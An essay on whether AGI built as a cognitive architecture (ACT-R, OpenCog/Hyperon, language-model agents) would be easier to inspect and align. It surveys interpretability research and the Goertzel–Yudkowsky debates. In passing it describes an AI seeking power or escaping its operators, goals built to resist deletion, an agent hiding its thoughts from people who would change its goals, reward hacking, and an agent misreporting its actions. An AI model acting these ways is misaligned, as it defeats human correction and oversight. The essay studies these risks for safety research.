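# Would AGI built as a cognitive architecture be safer or easier to interpret? The debate among alignment writers

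## What a cognitive architecture is and why it might be safer

A cognitive architecture is a design that divides a mind into specified parts, such as memories, goals and a mechanism for choosing actions, and fixes how those parts interact. Psychologists use such designs to model human thought, and computer scientists use them to run artificial agents. AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Some writers in the field argue that a cognitive architecture would be a safer basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because people could inspect and align it more easily than one large trained network. Their critics answer that separating a system into parts does not make what it later learns readable.

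A small system shows where the hope of easier inspection comes from.

### Adding five and two in ACT-R

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University as a theory of human thinking. It is also software, and the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) introduces it with a program that adds 2 and 5.

ACT-R keeps facts in a long-term store as small records with named slots, called chunks. The fact that 3 + 4 = 7, for instance, is a chunk of the type "addition-fact" with one slot for each number and one for the sum. Two scratch-pads, or buffers, hold one chunk each. The goal buffer contains the current goal, and the retrieval buffer contains the fact last fetched from the store. The system works by applying if-then rules. The "if" part of a rule tests what is in the buffers, and the "then" part changes a buffer or requests another fact. Several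 rules may match at once, but only one fires at a time, and each firing takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time.

The program for 5 + 2 contains no addition facts at all. It has a list of which number follows which, up to ten, and it adds by counting upwards. Its goal record starts with 5 and 2 filled in and with two empty slots, "sum" and "count". Four rules then do the work:

| Time (seconds) | Rule that fires | Sum | Count | Fact requested next |
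|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | initialize-addition | 5 | 0 | what follows 5 |
| 0.150 | increment-sum | 6 | 0 | what follows 0 |
| 0.250 | increment-count | 6 | 1 | what follows 6 |
| 0.350 | increment-sum | 7 | 1 | what follows 1 |
| 0.450 | increment-count | 7 | 2 | what follows 7 |
| 0.500 | terminate-addition | 7 | empty | none |

At any row an inspector can read the goal, the running total, the fact just retrieved from memory, and the rule that fired, with actual values in place of its variables. One tool in the software halts the program before every event, and another displays the contents of each buffer. The rows also show small inefficiencies. By 0.450 seconds the count has reached 2 and the task is done, but the rule still requests the number after 7, which arrives unused as the program stops.

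A person can also change a program's goal. Another program in the tutorial works out whether a canary is a bird. One typed command puts a different record in the goal buffer, and the program then works out whether a canary is an animal.

### The same skill in a trained network

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic layers that turns a text into a prediction of the next word. It has no goal buffer or list of rules. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what each layer computes, and training adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the predictions improve. The trained network can add, but no single weight holds the fact that 6 follows 5. Anyone with the file can print every weight, but it is hard to find out what the weights do together.

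Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial AI model from Anthropic. They replaced part of the network with a more readable substitute made of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other calculates the last digit from the 6 and the 9, which gives 5, and the two results combine to produce 95.

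The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a fair account of how people explain addition, but it poorly describes what the tracing had found in the network. The ACT-R tutorial ends with an exercise on a similar sum, 36 + 47, in which the ACT-R model does carry the 1. A rule named "process-carry" fires at 0.250 seconds, and its firing is recorded in the log.

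Researchers can get further than this with some networks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. For a number *n*, the model's internal state contains approximate values of sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*) for several periods *T*, including 2, 5 and 10. Each pair of values gives a position on a circle. On the circle of period 10, the number 14 lies four tenths of the way round, which fixes its last digit, and on the circle of period 2 its position shows that it is even. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there, do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

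To check that the model's internal state contained 14, Feucht and colleagues copied part of that state from a question about months into a run on an unrelated addition problem. The model then produced the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never produced a month.

Researchers can partly interpret a neural network, but doing so takes research and the results are patchy, whereas an ACT-R user can inspect a model by opening a window in the software. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the findings for a prompt of only tens of words. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes how language models do arithmetic as an open problem that lacks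 a unified explanation.

That difference has long supported a rule of thumb. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), says that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, though there are exceptions.

### Explicit structure and learned content

The comparison is too favorable to ACT-R, though, because people wrote the counting facts and the four rules by hand and picked names like "increment-sum" so that other people would understand them. An AGI would have to learn most of what it knows, so we need to distinguish explicit structure from learned content. *Explicit structure* is the parts, connections and data formats that the designers wrote down. *Learned content* is what the system acquires by training or experience.

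ACT-R has both a fixed structure and learnable contents. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird, who works on Soar, notes that learning cannot modify the modules or the connections between them in either architecture. Nearly everything inside the modules can change. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) lists features of ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, including that all long-term memory content is learnable.

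Some of this learned content is numerical. Each ACT-R rule has a utility, a number that rises or falls with the rewards that follow the rule's use. When several rules match, their utilities help determine which one fires. Each fact has an activation, which reflects how recently and often the system has used it and affects whether the system retrieves it. An inspector can read these numbers, but a utility summarizes a long history of rewards that nobody can reconstruct from the number alone.

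ACT-R also learns new rules with practice. When two rules repeatedly fire one after the other, it can merge them into one and drop the memory lookup between them. In the addition program, merging the first two rules could produce a new rule that starts any sum of the form 5 + *n* (with *n* above zero) directly at 6. The new rule is easy to read and makes the program faster, but the log records fewer steps because the program no longer looks up what follows 5.

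It can also be unclear what a symbol means. Laird explains that the architecture, with few exceptions, processes a record by its form, regardless of its content. A symbol's meaning comes from how the system derived it from perception, what other symbols it connects to, and how the system uses it to reason and act. A programmer who types "shark" into a record vouches for the link between the word and the fish, but nobody does this for a symbol that the system creates itself. A commenter on *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* raised much the same worry about Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables joined by probabilities. The commenter pointed out that querying such a net's beliefs about X assumes that it contains a node for exactly what people mean by X.

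Neural networks have explicit structure too. Llama's designers chose how many layers it has and how they connect, but did not assign jobs to the layers. Addition ended up in layer 18 through training, and Feucht and colleagues had to find it. With a cognitive architecture, an inspector knows where to look for a goal or a memory, but how much they understand of what they find there depends on the content.

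### Three claims inside "safer"

Someone who calls such a design safer may mean that people can read the system's beliefs and plans. Alignment writers often discuss this as interpretability, but a more exact word is inspectability, which is how far a person can find out from a system's internals what it believes, wants and plans. They may also mean that people can set and edit the system's goals directly, or that people can watch its abilities grow and so notice in time when it becomes dangerous. These claims tend to be true together, and all three are true of the addition program, but in a larger system one can be true while another is false.

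Being able to read a system's goal does not guarantee that editing it will fully change the system's behaviour. Replacing the record in ACT-R's goal buffer works because the rules consult that buffer. But if the system has practised for months under an old goal, swapping in a new one leaves its learned utilities unchanged, and wherever both goals use the same rules, the old rewards still influence which rules it chooses. Feucht and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama. They could read the sum in the network's internal state and change the answer by writing in a different sum, but only at ten times its usual strength. They suspect that these features alone do not fully override the computation in later layers. A sophisticated agent might also work to restore the goal that its operators had removed. Designers therefore have to secure corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct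 it, change its goals or switch it off, in addition to legible goals.

The limits of a system's abilities may be harder to predict from its contents in a large architecture than in the addition program, where a reader can see that the counting facts stop at ten and so the sums do too. On Laird's account, complex thought in ACT-R and Soar comes from long sequences of simple cycles. Neither architecture has a separate module for planning or language, so an inspector can't judge how good the system has become at planning by examining one module. A few new rules might combine with thousands of old ones to make a whole class of tasks possible, and the practical way to find out is to test the system on those tasks.

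Being able to read a system's plans completely and accurately would not by itself prevent harm. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced AI systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways in pursuit of their goals. Money and computing capacity are useful for almost any goal. The line "rent more servers" in a plan may accurately describe what the system intends to do, but it looks the same whether the system is running a payroll or preparing to escape its operators' control. Somebody would still have to read the line, work out what it would lead to, and be able and willing to stop the system before it acts.

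The record of which rules fired can also be too long for people to read. At 50 milliseconds per rule, ACT-R can fire up to 72,000 rules in an hour of simulated time. People would need software to pick out the lines that matter, and they would then have to trust that software.

### The designs in dispute

Alignment writers debate two families of design. One is OpenCog and its successor Hyperon, in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues combine several reasoning and learning methods around a shared store of knowledge. The other is the language-model agent, in which ordinary program code, called the scaffold, adds goals, memory, planning and tools to a language model. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Seth Herd named this combination the language-model cognitive architecture (LMCA).

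The families differ in where their readable text comes from. OpenCog follows the older idea of representing knowledge in a formal language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes language-model agents as pursuing goals that people specify in ordinary language and that the program stores in readable form.

They differ in capability too. The strongest AI systems of late 2026, including the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models, are built around language models and often work as agents. Any safety advantage of language-model agents would therefore apply to systems already in wide use. But most of these agents' competence comes from the trained network, and the explicit structure is the relatively small amount of code around it.

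## Goertzel's case for OpenCog and his dispute with the Singularity Institute

In 2008 the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded the start of OpenCog together with Goertzel's company Novamente, which also contributed the original code. Supporters of the Institute later told Goertzel they hoped the project would fail. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. When the Institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus, he dropped the title and stayed on as an adviser.

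He gave this account in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. The dispute was already old by then. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, visited Goertzel's earlier company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think much harder about safety. During the visit, Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself.

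### The Scary Idea

The "Scary Idea" is Goertzel's name for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear written argument for it, so he put one together from what the Institute's people had told him and what he had read.

The reconstruction has four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
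- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with values roughly like ours could still come to disregard us.
- A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent, is fairly likely once it reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

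Goertzel agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises. He finds the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubts the other three. He says human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggests that they are robust. He thinks a hard takeoff is possible, but only after some system has very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expects progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He has no strong sense of the odds that a takeoff would go well if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He expects those odds to depend on features of the system that researchers will identify by experimenting with early AGIs.

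That last answer is enough to resist "highly likely", but it gives no reason to think a disaster unlikely.

Goertzel also doubts that anyone can prove an AGI safe. He argues that a proof about a physical computer would rest on current physics, which may change. It would also need a mathematical definition of "safe" or "friendly", which is hard to write because people grasp human values largely through habit, empathy and experience. Even if those problems were solved, he thinks the only designs that could be proved safe would need far more computing power than anyone could supply.

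Goertzel's own example is GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes an outer design that can be wrapped around various AGI systems, with a powerful special-purpose AI inside it to estimate probabilities. He argues informally that such a system may keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. In the 2010 post, he called GOLEM closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but also horribly inefficient compared with OpenCog.

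Goertzel suspects that any AGI running on realistic hardware will have some "fundamental unpredictability". He does not argue in that post that OpenCog would be safer because people could read its internals. A system can be readable and still unpredictable. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source chess program, but the practical way to find out what it will play in a new position is to run it. If Goertzel is right, an inspector who had read an AGI's present goals and beliefs would still have to keep watching it.

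Goertzel proposes learning from experience instead of relying on proof. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work towards a theory of both. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. The plan depends on the early systems staying weak long enough for people to study them, so the dispute over takeoff speed matters more to it than the dispute over proof.

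### Ethics in six kinds of memory

Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt then worked out what the approach would mean for OpenCog's design. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, start from the view that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI and look for ways to improve the odds. One is to give the system every kind of ethical knowledge that people have, which they match to six kinds of memory:

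| Memory | Its part in ethics | What would hold it in OpenCog |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging a case by similar past cases | Experience of scenarios in which a teacher gave feedback |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling what another person feels | Representations of other people's emotions, triggered by perception |
| Declarative | Reasoning about right and wrong | Statements that people supply or the system extracts from experience |
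| Procedural | Good habits | Small programs modelled on ones tried in similar situations |
| Attentional | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical question | Learned patterns in what the system attends to |
| Intentional | Managing one's own goals | Explicit goals written in logic, and implicit goals in habitual patterns of activity |

This may be a good account of moral competence, but it makes OpenCog harder to inspect. A person could most easily read its declarative knowledge and explicit goals as statements. To find out how OpenCog would treat people, an inspector would also have to interpret its habits, patterns of attention and implicit goals.

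Goertzel and Pitt recommend that an AGI's goal system depart from the human model. Designers would write one or more "top goals", the system would use its own intelligence to derive subgoals from them, and the explicit pursuit of these goals would govern a significant share of its activity. The share need not be 100 percent, because OpenCog's design also allows for "spontaneous" activity. They admit that other processes might still make the AGI act against its stated goals, depending on the goal system's role in the whole. The goals in their test systems were modest. An OpenCog character in a virtual world sought energy, certainty and company, and its developers had not chosen these drives to make it friendly.

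They want the top goals to be stable, and suggest embedding each one in a network of related concepts. If somebody deleted the goal, those concepts might still influence the system in much the same way. That protects a good goal against accidental loss, but it would also make the system less corrigible, because operators who had written a bad goal would find it harder to remove.

The paper does argue for making AGIs easy to inspect, but by other AGIs. In a community of AGIs with similar ethics, the members could correct one that went wrong, and they could do so better if they could easily read one another's minds. Goertzel and Pitt conclude that this favours representing knowledge explicitly. The ideal would be a system like Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge in formal logic, but they note that most AGI researchers doubt a fully explicit system could reach advanced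 AGI on feasible hardware. OpenCog combines logic with a part that resembles a neural network.

Even two copies of OpenCog would have trouble understanding each other, because each would learn new concepts from its own experience, and some might not translate compactly into any shared symbols. The design therefore included a translator called Psynese, which nobody had built as of 2012. A human inspector would presumably need a translator even more, since a human shares much less with an OpenCog system than another OpenCog does.

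### What the Institute wanted

The Institute's writers had been interested in the design of minds from the start. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture a benevolent AI would need, with chapters on "cleanly causal" goal systems. In a blurb, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

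Yudkowsky also distrusted methods that work for reasons nobody understands. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he listed ways to wipe out humanity that would be easier than building a friendly AI. One was to try designs until a few worked, not necessarily knowing why, and combine them into a self-improving system. Another was to let a system modify itself by a process such as directed evolution, which does not keep its target fixed. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that nobody can add friendliness to a finished design.

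Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, debated Goertzel in writing in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He agreed that the Scary Idea was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. Goertzel complained that the Institute's people kept bringing up random minds when nobody was proposing to build one. He proposed to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and then to raise it with care.

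Their deepest disagreement was about how goals relate to intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel replied that this may be true in principle but matters little. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world a system's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He doubted that a superintelligence would ever devote itself to turning the universe into Mickey Mouse figures. Muehlhauser could not see why a system would drop a goal because people find it stupid. An intelligent system has a reason to protect its present goal, since keeping that goal helps the system achieve it.

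Inspection matters more if intelligence and goals are independent, because we then can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence and somebody has to check them. Goertzel thinks the two go together, in which case we could rely more on a good upbringing to give the system good goals.

Goertzel's reasoning also raises a problem for his own design. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems will probably run partly on implicit processes and may drift away from certain goals. He expected drift to carry a system away from stupid goals. But unless something about drift favours kindness, it could equally carry a system away from the benevolent top goals its designers wrote. Goertzel acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument on this point. He also said that his confidence in a benevolent OpenCog was a strong intuition, and that reason alone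 supported only the weaker claim that it seemed plausible.

The Institute's fullest discussion of transparency is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of a 2013 discussion in which Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky described an AI that can make its users happy only by making them smile. Its programmers see it work 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it covers everything in smiley faces. The AI could already distinguish smiles from happiness, but its programmers had seen only its behaviour and did not know its goal. Yudkowsky said that less transparent internals make unforeseen failures more likely.

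Amodei and Steinhardt were not persuaded by the example. They thought an AI that can reliably make people smile must have a detailed model of people, and they found it strange that anyone would give such a system so crude a goal. But neither objection shows how programmers could tell from good behaviour alone which goal they had actually given it.

This is a more direct argument for inspectability than anything in Goertzel's 2010 post, but Yudkowsky did not ask for every part to be readable. He was basically happy to put a well-understood statistical vision system inside a friendly AI, because it would supply beliefs and make no decisions. He worried about a process that mutates policies, tries them in simulation and keeps the best, especially one that can change the system itself. Explicit structure could help here because it lets designers keep the parts that form beliefs separate from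 the parts that choose actions or rewrite code.

Readable goals alone would not have satisfied him. He expected about 10 percent of the work to be getting the AI's top-level goal specification right, and 90 percent to be designing the rest of the AI so that the specification keeps working as the system improves itself. False beliefs tend to show up because they lead to failed predictions, but if a tenth of a system's goals changed, nothing it observed would reveal the error. Even a fully legible OpenCog could therefore pass an inspection and then have different goals after rewriting itself.

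The Institute also wanted designs that people could understand, but it required goals that would survive self-modification as well. It wanted this settled before anyone built a powerful system. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and special-purpose algorithms, very different from what people would build if they started with safety. Yudkowsky thought individual pieces of such a system might be reusable, but that probably no one could make the whole system friendly afterwards. Steinhardt was less sure that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later they can add it to a system.

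Goertzel also cared about stable goals. In 2008 he announced a speculative paper on "goal drift" and warned readers that its equations proved nothing (Goertzel, 2008). In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), he was still looking for a way to let an AGI rewrite itself while preserving certain critical features. He and the Institute were concerned with much the same problem, but he was willing to build AGI before it was solved.

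### "Observability" in Hyperon

In a 2025 post responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel says his team is designing Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency. He says this makes good outcomes more likely but doesn't guarantee them. He also calls for "transparent" development, meaning an open and democratic process, but makes no argument about reading the system's thoughts.

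Goertzel makes that argument in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), a response to proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for handling AI that improves AI. He names seven conditions that determine whether an open, decentralised AGI would be safer than a closed one. One is "observability", which means whether people can tell if a system is becoming dangerous, has rewritten its own code or has been copied. He writes that people have to infer a transformer's goals from its behaviour, whereas Hyperon's thinking is more explicit, and he points to four components.

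The AtomSpace is the shared store of knowledge, a network of weighted items and links that the other components read and change. An inspector can query it, for example to find everything the system has recorded about a certain person. As with Bayes nets, the inspector's concepts have to match the system's. Psynese was meant to solve this problem between machines.

PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks) draws conclusions from uncertain statements. For example, it might reason that a message asks for a password, that such messages are usually fraudulent, and that this one is therefore probably fraudulent. An inspector can read each step and see how much confidence the system places in it. But Goertzel explains in the same post that PLN does not require the system's beliefs to be consistent overall. It assembles a consistent picture of one part of the world when a task requires it. A chain of reasoning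 therefore shows how the system reached one conclusion on one occasion, and another chain from the same set of beliefs might support the opposite.

MOSES is an evolutionary method that writes small programs, tests them and keeps the better ones. Its products are "literally programs", so people can read their code. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky gave a "goop of evolving programs" as an example of a black box he would be nervous about putting inside a friendly AI. Both men could be right, depending on the size and number of the programs. OpenCog's program learning favours short programs, which a person can follow line by line. But a large evolved program, or thousands of small ones working together, may not make sense to anyone.

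ECAN (Economic Attention Networks) allocates the system's limited attention among items in the AtomSpace. A trace would show an inspector that an item about, say, server passwords had suddenly become important. This would be a useful warning, but the inspector would have to look elsewhere to find out why it had.

Hyperon also contains neural networks, which Goertzel's four examples leave out. An inspector could learn less from the readable parts if more of the system's competence ended up in those networks. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel introduces OmegaClaw, the first product of the Hyperon project that ordinary people can easily chat with. He reports that one of these agents, Max, read a paper on honesty, applied it to its own past behaviour and then modified itself. The story shows that self-modification is already a practical matter for the project, but it is an anecdote about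 a conversation and does not test whether people can work out an agent's goals from its internals.

Goertzel also argues that a "legible takeoff" is safer at any speed. If Hyperon improves through new MOSES programs and revised PLN beliefs, he says, people can observe and reason about its abilities as they grow. But in a fast takeoff, the list of changes, like ACT-R's log of rules, would soon be too long for people to read without other software.

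Goertzel also says that public, inspectable thinking on a blockchain gives more observability than a sealed corporate laboratory. Public access would have the real advantage of letting outsiders check a developer's statements, but it would not make the contents understandable. Goertzel acknowledges this when he describes neural networks with published weights as black boxes. In the comments, a reader who runs a small group of AI agents said that one of them had reported an action that never took place. He caught the error without reading the agent's internals, by having a separate layer check the report against the actual state of the system.

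Goertzel lists three weak points in his case. A small group with a lesser AGI might still build a biological weapon, and defenders cannot take back a released pathogen. A rich adversary, such as a state, might reproduce enough of the network's advantages outside it. Wealthy participants might also take control of the network's governance. He does not list the possibility that people will be unable to understand Hyperon's contents once it has learned as much as an AGI would need to know. His answer to the governance problem includes constitutional limits on what the network may do. Whoever enforces those limits will have to recognise a breach by examining knowledge that the system largely wrote itself.

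## Seth Herd's case for language-model agents that reason in English

Herd proposed that agents think in a language people already read, whereas inspecting Hyperon requires learning the formal language in which it stores its knowledge. Herd spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural network models of the brain, and now works on alignment as a research fellow at the Astera Institute. In 2023, programmers were releasing scripts such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly called a language model to pursue a goal. Herd recognised that these scripts had most of the parts of a cognitive architecture.

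Herd knew ACT-R well because he had worked on a version that used a neural network for vision. ACT-R chooses each step by matching rules, while his language-model cognitive architecture (LMCA) uses a language model to choose.

### How the agent works

Herd compares a language model on its own to a person who produces language fluently and automatically but has no memory for events and little ability to stop and think. The model's user makes up for this by setting a goal, writing a prompt, judging the answer and trying again if it is poor. Psychologists call this management of one's own thinking "executive function". An LMCA moves much of it from the user into a script.

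Suppose the user wants a hairbrush. The script gives the language model this goal and prompts it for subgoals, such as finding a brush and placing an order. It then prompts the model for an action towards the first subgoal, carries the action out, and calls the model again to check whether it worked. If it did, the agent moves on. AutoGPT often lost track of its task or repeated itself, and Herd suggested fixing this with more calls of the same kind, such as one to check whether the recent steps seem repetitive.

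Episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, consists of text files recording what the agent did earlier. A search finds passages similar in meaning to the present situation, and the script pastes them into the next prompt. If the hairbrush order fails, the script can call the model again to identify which part was difficult. If it was the checkout page, the search will look for past orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a brush at all, the search may find an episode in which a shop used another name for one. Herd expected most of the gains to come from combining components in this way.

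Tools give the agent abilities that the language model lacks. HuggingGPT, another system from 2023, put descriptions of other AI programs into the prompt, along with one to 40 examples of how to call them. The language model then picked a program and wrote the call, though not always correctly.

The record of such a run contains the goal, subgoals, actions and stated reasons in English, but not the calculations inside the language model that produced them.

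### A decision rule anyone can read

Herd also sketched how an agent might make a hard decision. The language model scores an option's expected reward, its risk and the current time pressure. The script subtracts the risk from the reward and adds the time pressure. If the total is below 5, the agent predicts the outcome again and updates its scores. If the option still falls short, the agent considers another one. Once time pressure passes 10, it returns to the parent goal and looks for a plan that avoids the decision.

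In an invented example, an agent considering whether to delete some old files has scores of 7 for reward, 4 for risk and 1 for time pressure. The total is 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, so the agent thinks again. It finds a backup and lowers the risk to 2, which raises the total to 6, and it deletes the files.

Because the rule is in plain English, a reader can check it for mistakes. With a time pressure of 2, the first total would have been 5, and the agent would have deleted the files without discovering the backup. Herd's wording is also inconsistent, adding time pressure in the first test but subtracting it in the second. Taken literally, the second test gives 7 − 2 − 1 = 4, and the agent would abandon an option it had just found to be safer. This is probably a slip in a quick sketch, which Herd admits looks arbitrary.

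The scores are harder to check. The log would show the risk score falling from 4 to 2 next to a sentence about a backup, but because the language model is opaque, we can't tell from the log whether the backup is why the score fell.

### Natural language alignment

Herd called his approach to safety natural language alignment. A person gives the agent its goals, including ethical ones, in English, and the agent reasons about them in English. The script can keep putting the goals back into the prompt so that they continue to guide the agent. Herd thought GPT-4 already balanced ethical and practical goals much as a well-informed person does.

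The agent's plans are in English too, so people can read them before it acts. Herd proposed that the script make the agent check each plan against its goals. The agent would call in a human if the plan might violate its ethical goals, change its goals or remove it from human control. He warned against leaving this judgment entirely to the agent. In *System 2 alignment* (2025), he suggests having a different model or a fresh copy of the same one review the plan, since an agent that has reasoned its way to a bad plan will probably approve it.

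Much of the appeal was practical. Herd thought companies would build these agents anyway because they would be useful and cheap to develop. A company already needs checks to keep its agent on task and stop it from wasting the customer's money, and it can use the same checks for safety at little extra cost. Most of the other promising proposals he knew of required new training methods, and it was unclear who would pay for them.

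A readable goal can still be a bad one. David Shapiro, who had written about natural-language cognitive architectures before Herd, proposed that AI systems should reduce suffering and increase prosperity and understanding in the universe. Herd expected those goals to produce a world with no humans and many prosperous AIs that do not suffer.

Herd listed other problems himself. A language model's text might carry a hidden meaning or differ from the processing that produced it. A capable agent's transcripts, like ACT-R's log, would soon be too long for people to read. The agent's understanding of its goals could also drift as it learned. For example, it might decide that "person" means any sentient entity, and then interpret an instruction to protect people differently even though the wording had not changed.

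To limit drift, Herd suggested making goal stability one of the agent's top-level goals. In a footnote, he noted that this could conflict with corrigibility, because an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to stop users from reading its thoughts, since they might then change those goals. Goertzel and Pitt's deletion-resistant goals created the same difficulty for OpenCog.

### How much safer?

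Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a similar case in 2023, arguing that language agents ease three problems. The first is that designers often reward the wrong thing. In an experiment they cite, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can be told to stack the bricks. The second problem is that a trained system may learn the wrong goal from its examples, as when one trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless. The third is uninterpretability, which they argue language agents ease because they store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences.

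They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AGI, once built, escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower three of them, and they give two illustrations because they are unsure how far to go:

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
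|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The risk falls about 200-fold in one case and about fivefold in the other, so the result depends heavily on what "very substantially" means. Both cases also include a large benefit from readability. The third probability falls because people, or weaker AI systems, could disable the agent after detecting its plan to seek power, but this works only if the plan appears in the text.

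Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the underlying language model might have goals of its own. They replied that nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They added that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's readable memory. The first argument suited the agents of 2023 better than current ones, because developers now train models specifically to act as agents. The second still has some force, provided that people can recognise a scheme in the memory.

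Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, also thought in 2023 that language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He argued that their parts do tasks people understand and are joined by interfaces people understand. At each step, the model takes an action that a person would rate highly. If agents work well, developers can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he thought was less likely to be deceptive.

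In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, where Christiano made this argument, Oliver Habryka doubted that agents would stay that way. He expected developers to train them end to end, rewarding success on complicated tasks and letting the model work out how to do them. He predicted that their written reasoning would become less faithful as they grew more capable. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He offered to bet that the gap between a model's snap judgments and its answers after written reasoning would keep growing.

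### From scripts to trained reasoning

Both men were partly right. Written reasoning did become central to what the best models can do, but developers achieved this by training models. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first convincing results from training models to form their own chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Herd and Christiano were writing about scripts at around the same time.

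*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a reasoning model writes at length before it acts or answers, and that training rewards it for a good final result. Nobody directly grades the text in between, but text that leads to good results becomes more common. The model can therefore learn to break down a problem, notice a mistake or try another approach without a script that specifies those steps.

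By February 2026, Herd thought trained reasoning models had largely eclipsed the early scripts for particular thinking strategies, as he writes in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Some scripts still help, and he cites one that questions each step of a solution and improved even GPT-5's results in mathematics. But he also describes a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared the reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud. Prompting models to use the kind of thinking that had worked best on a problem helped in some cases and hurt in almost as many.

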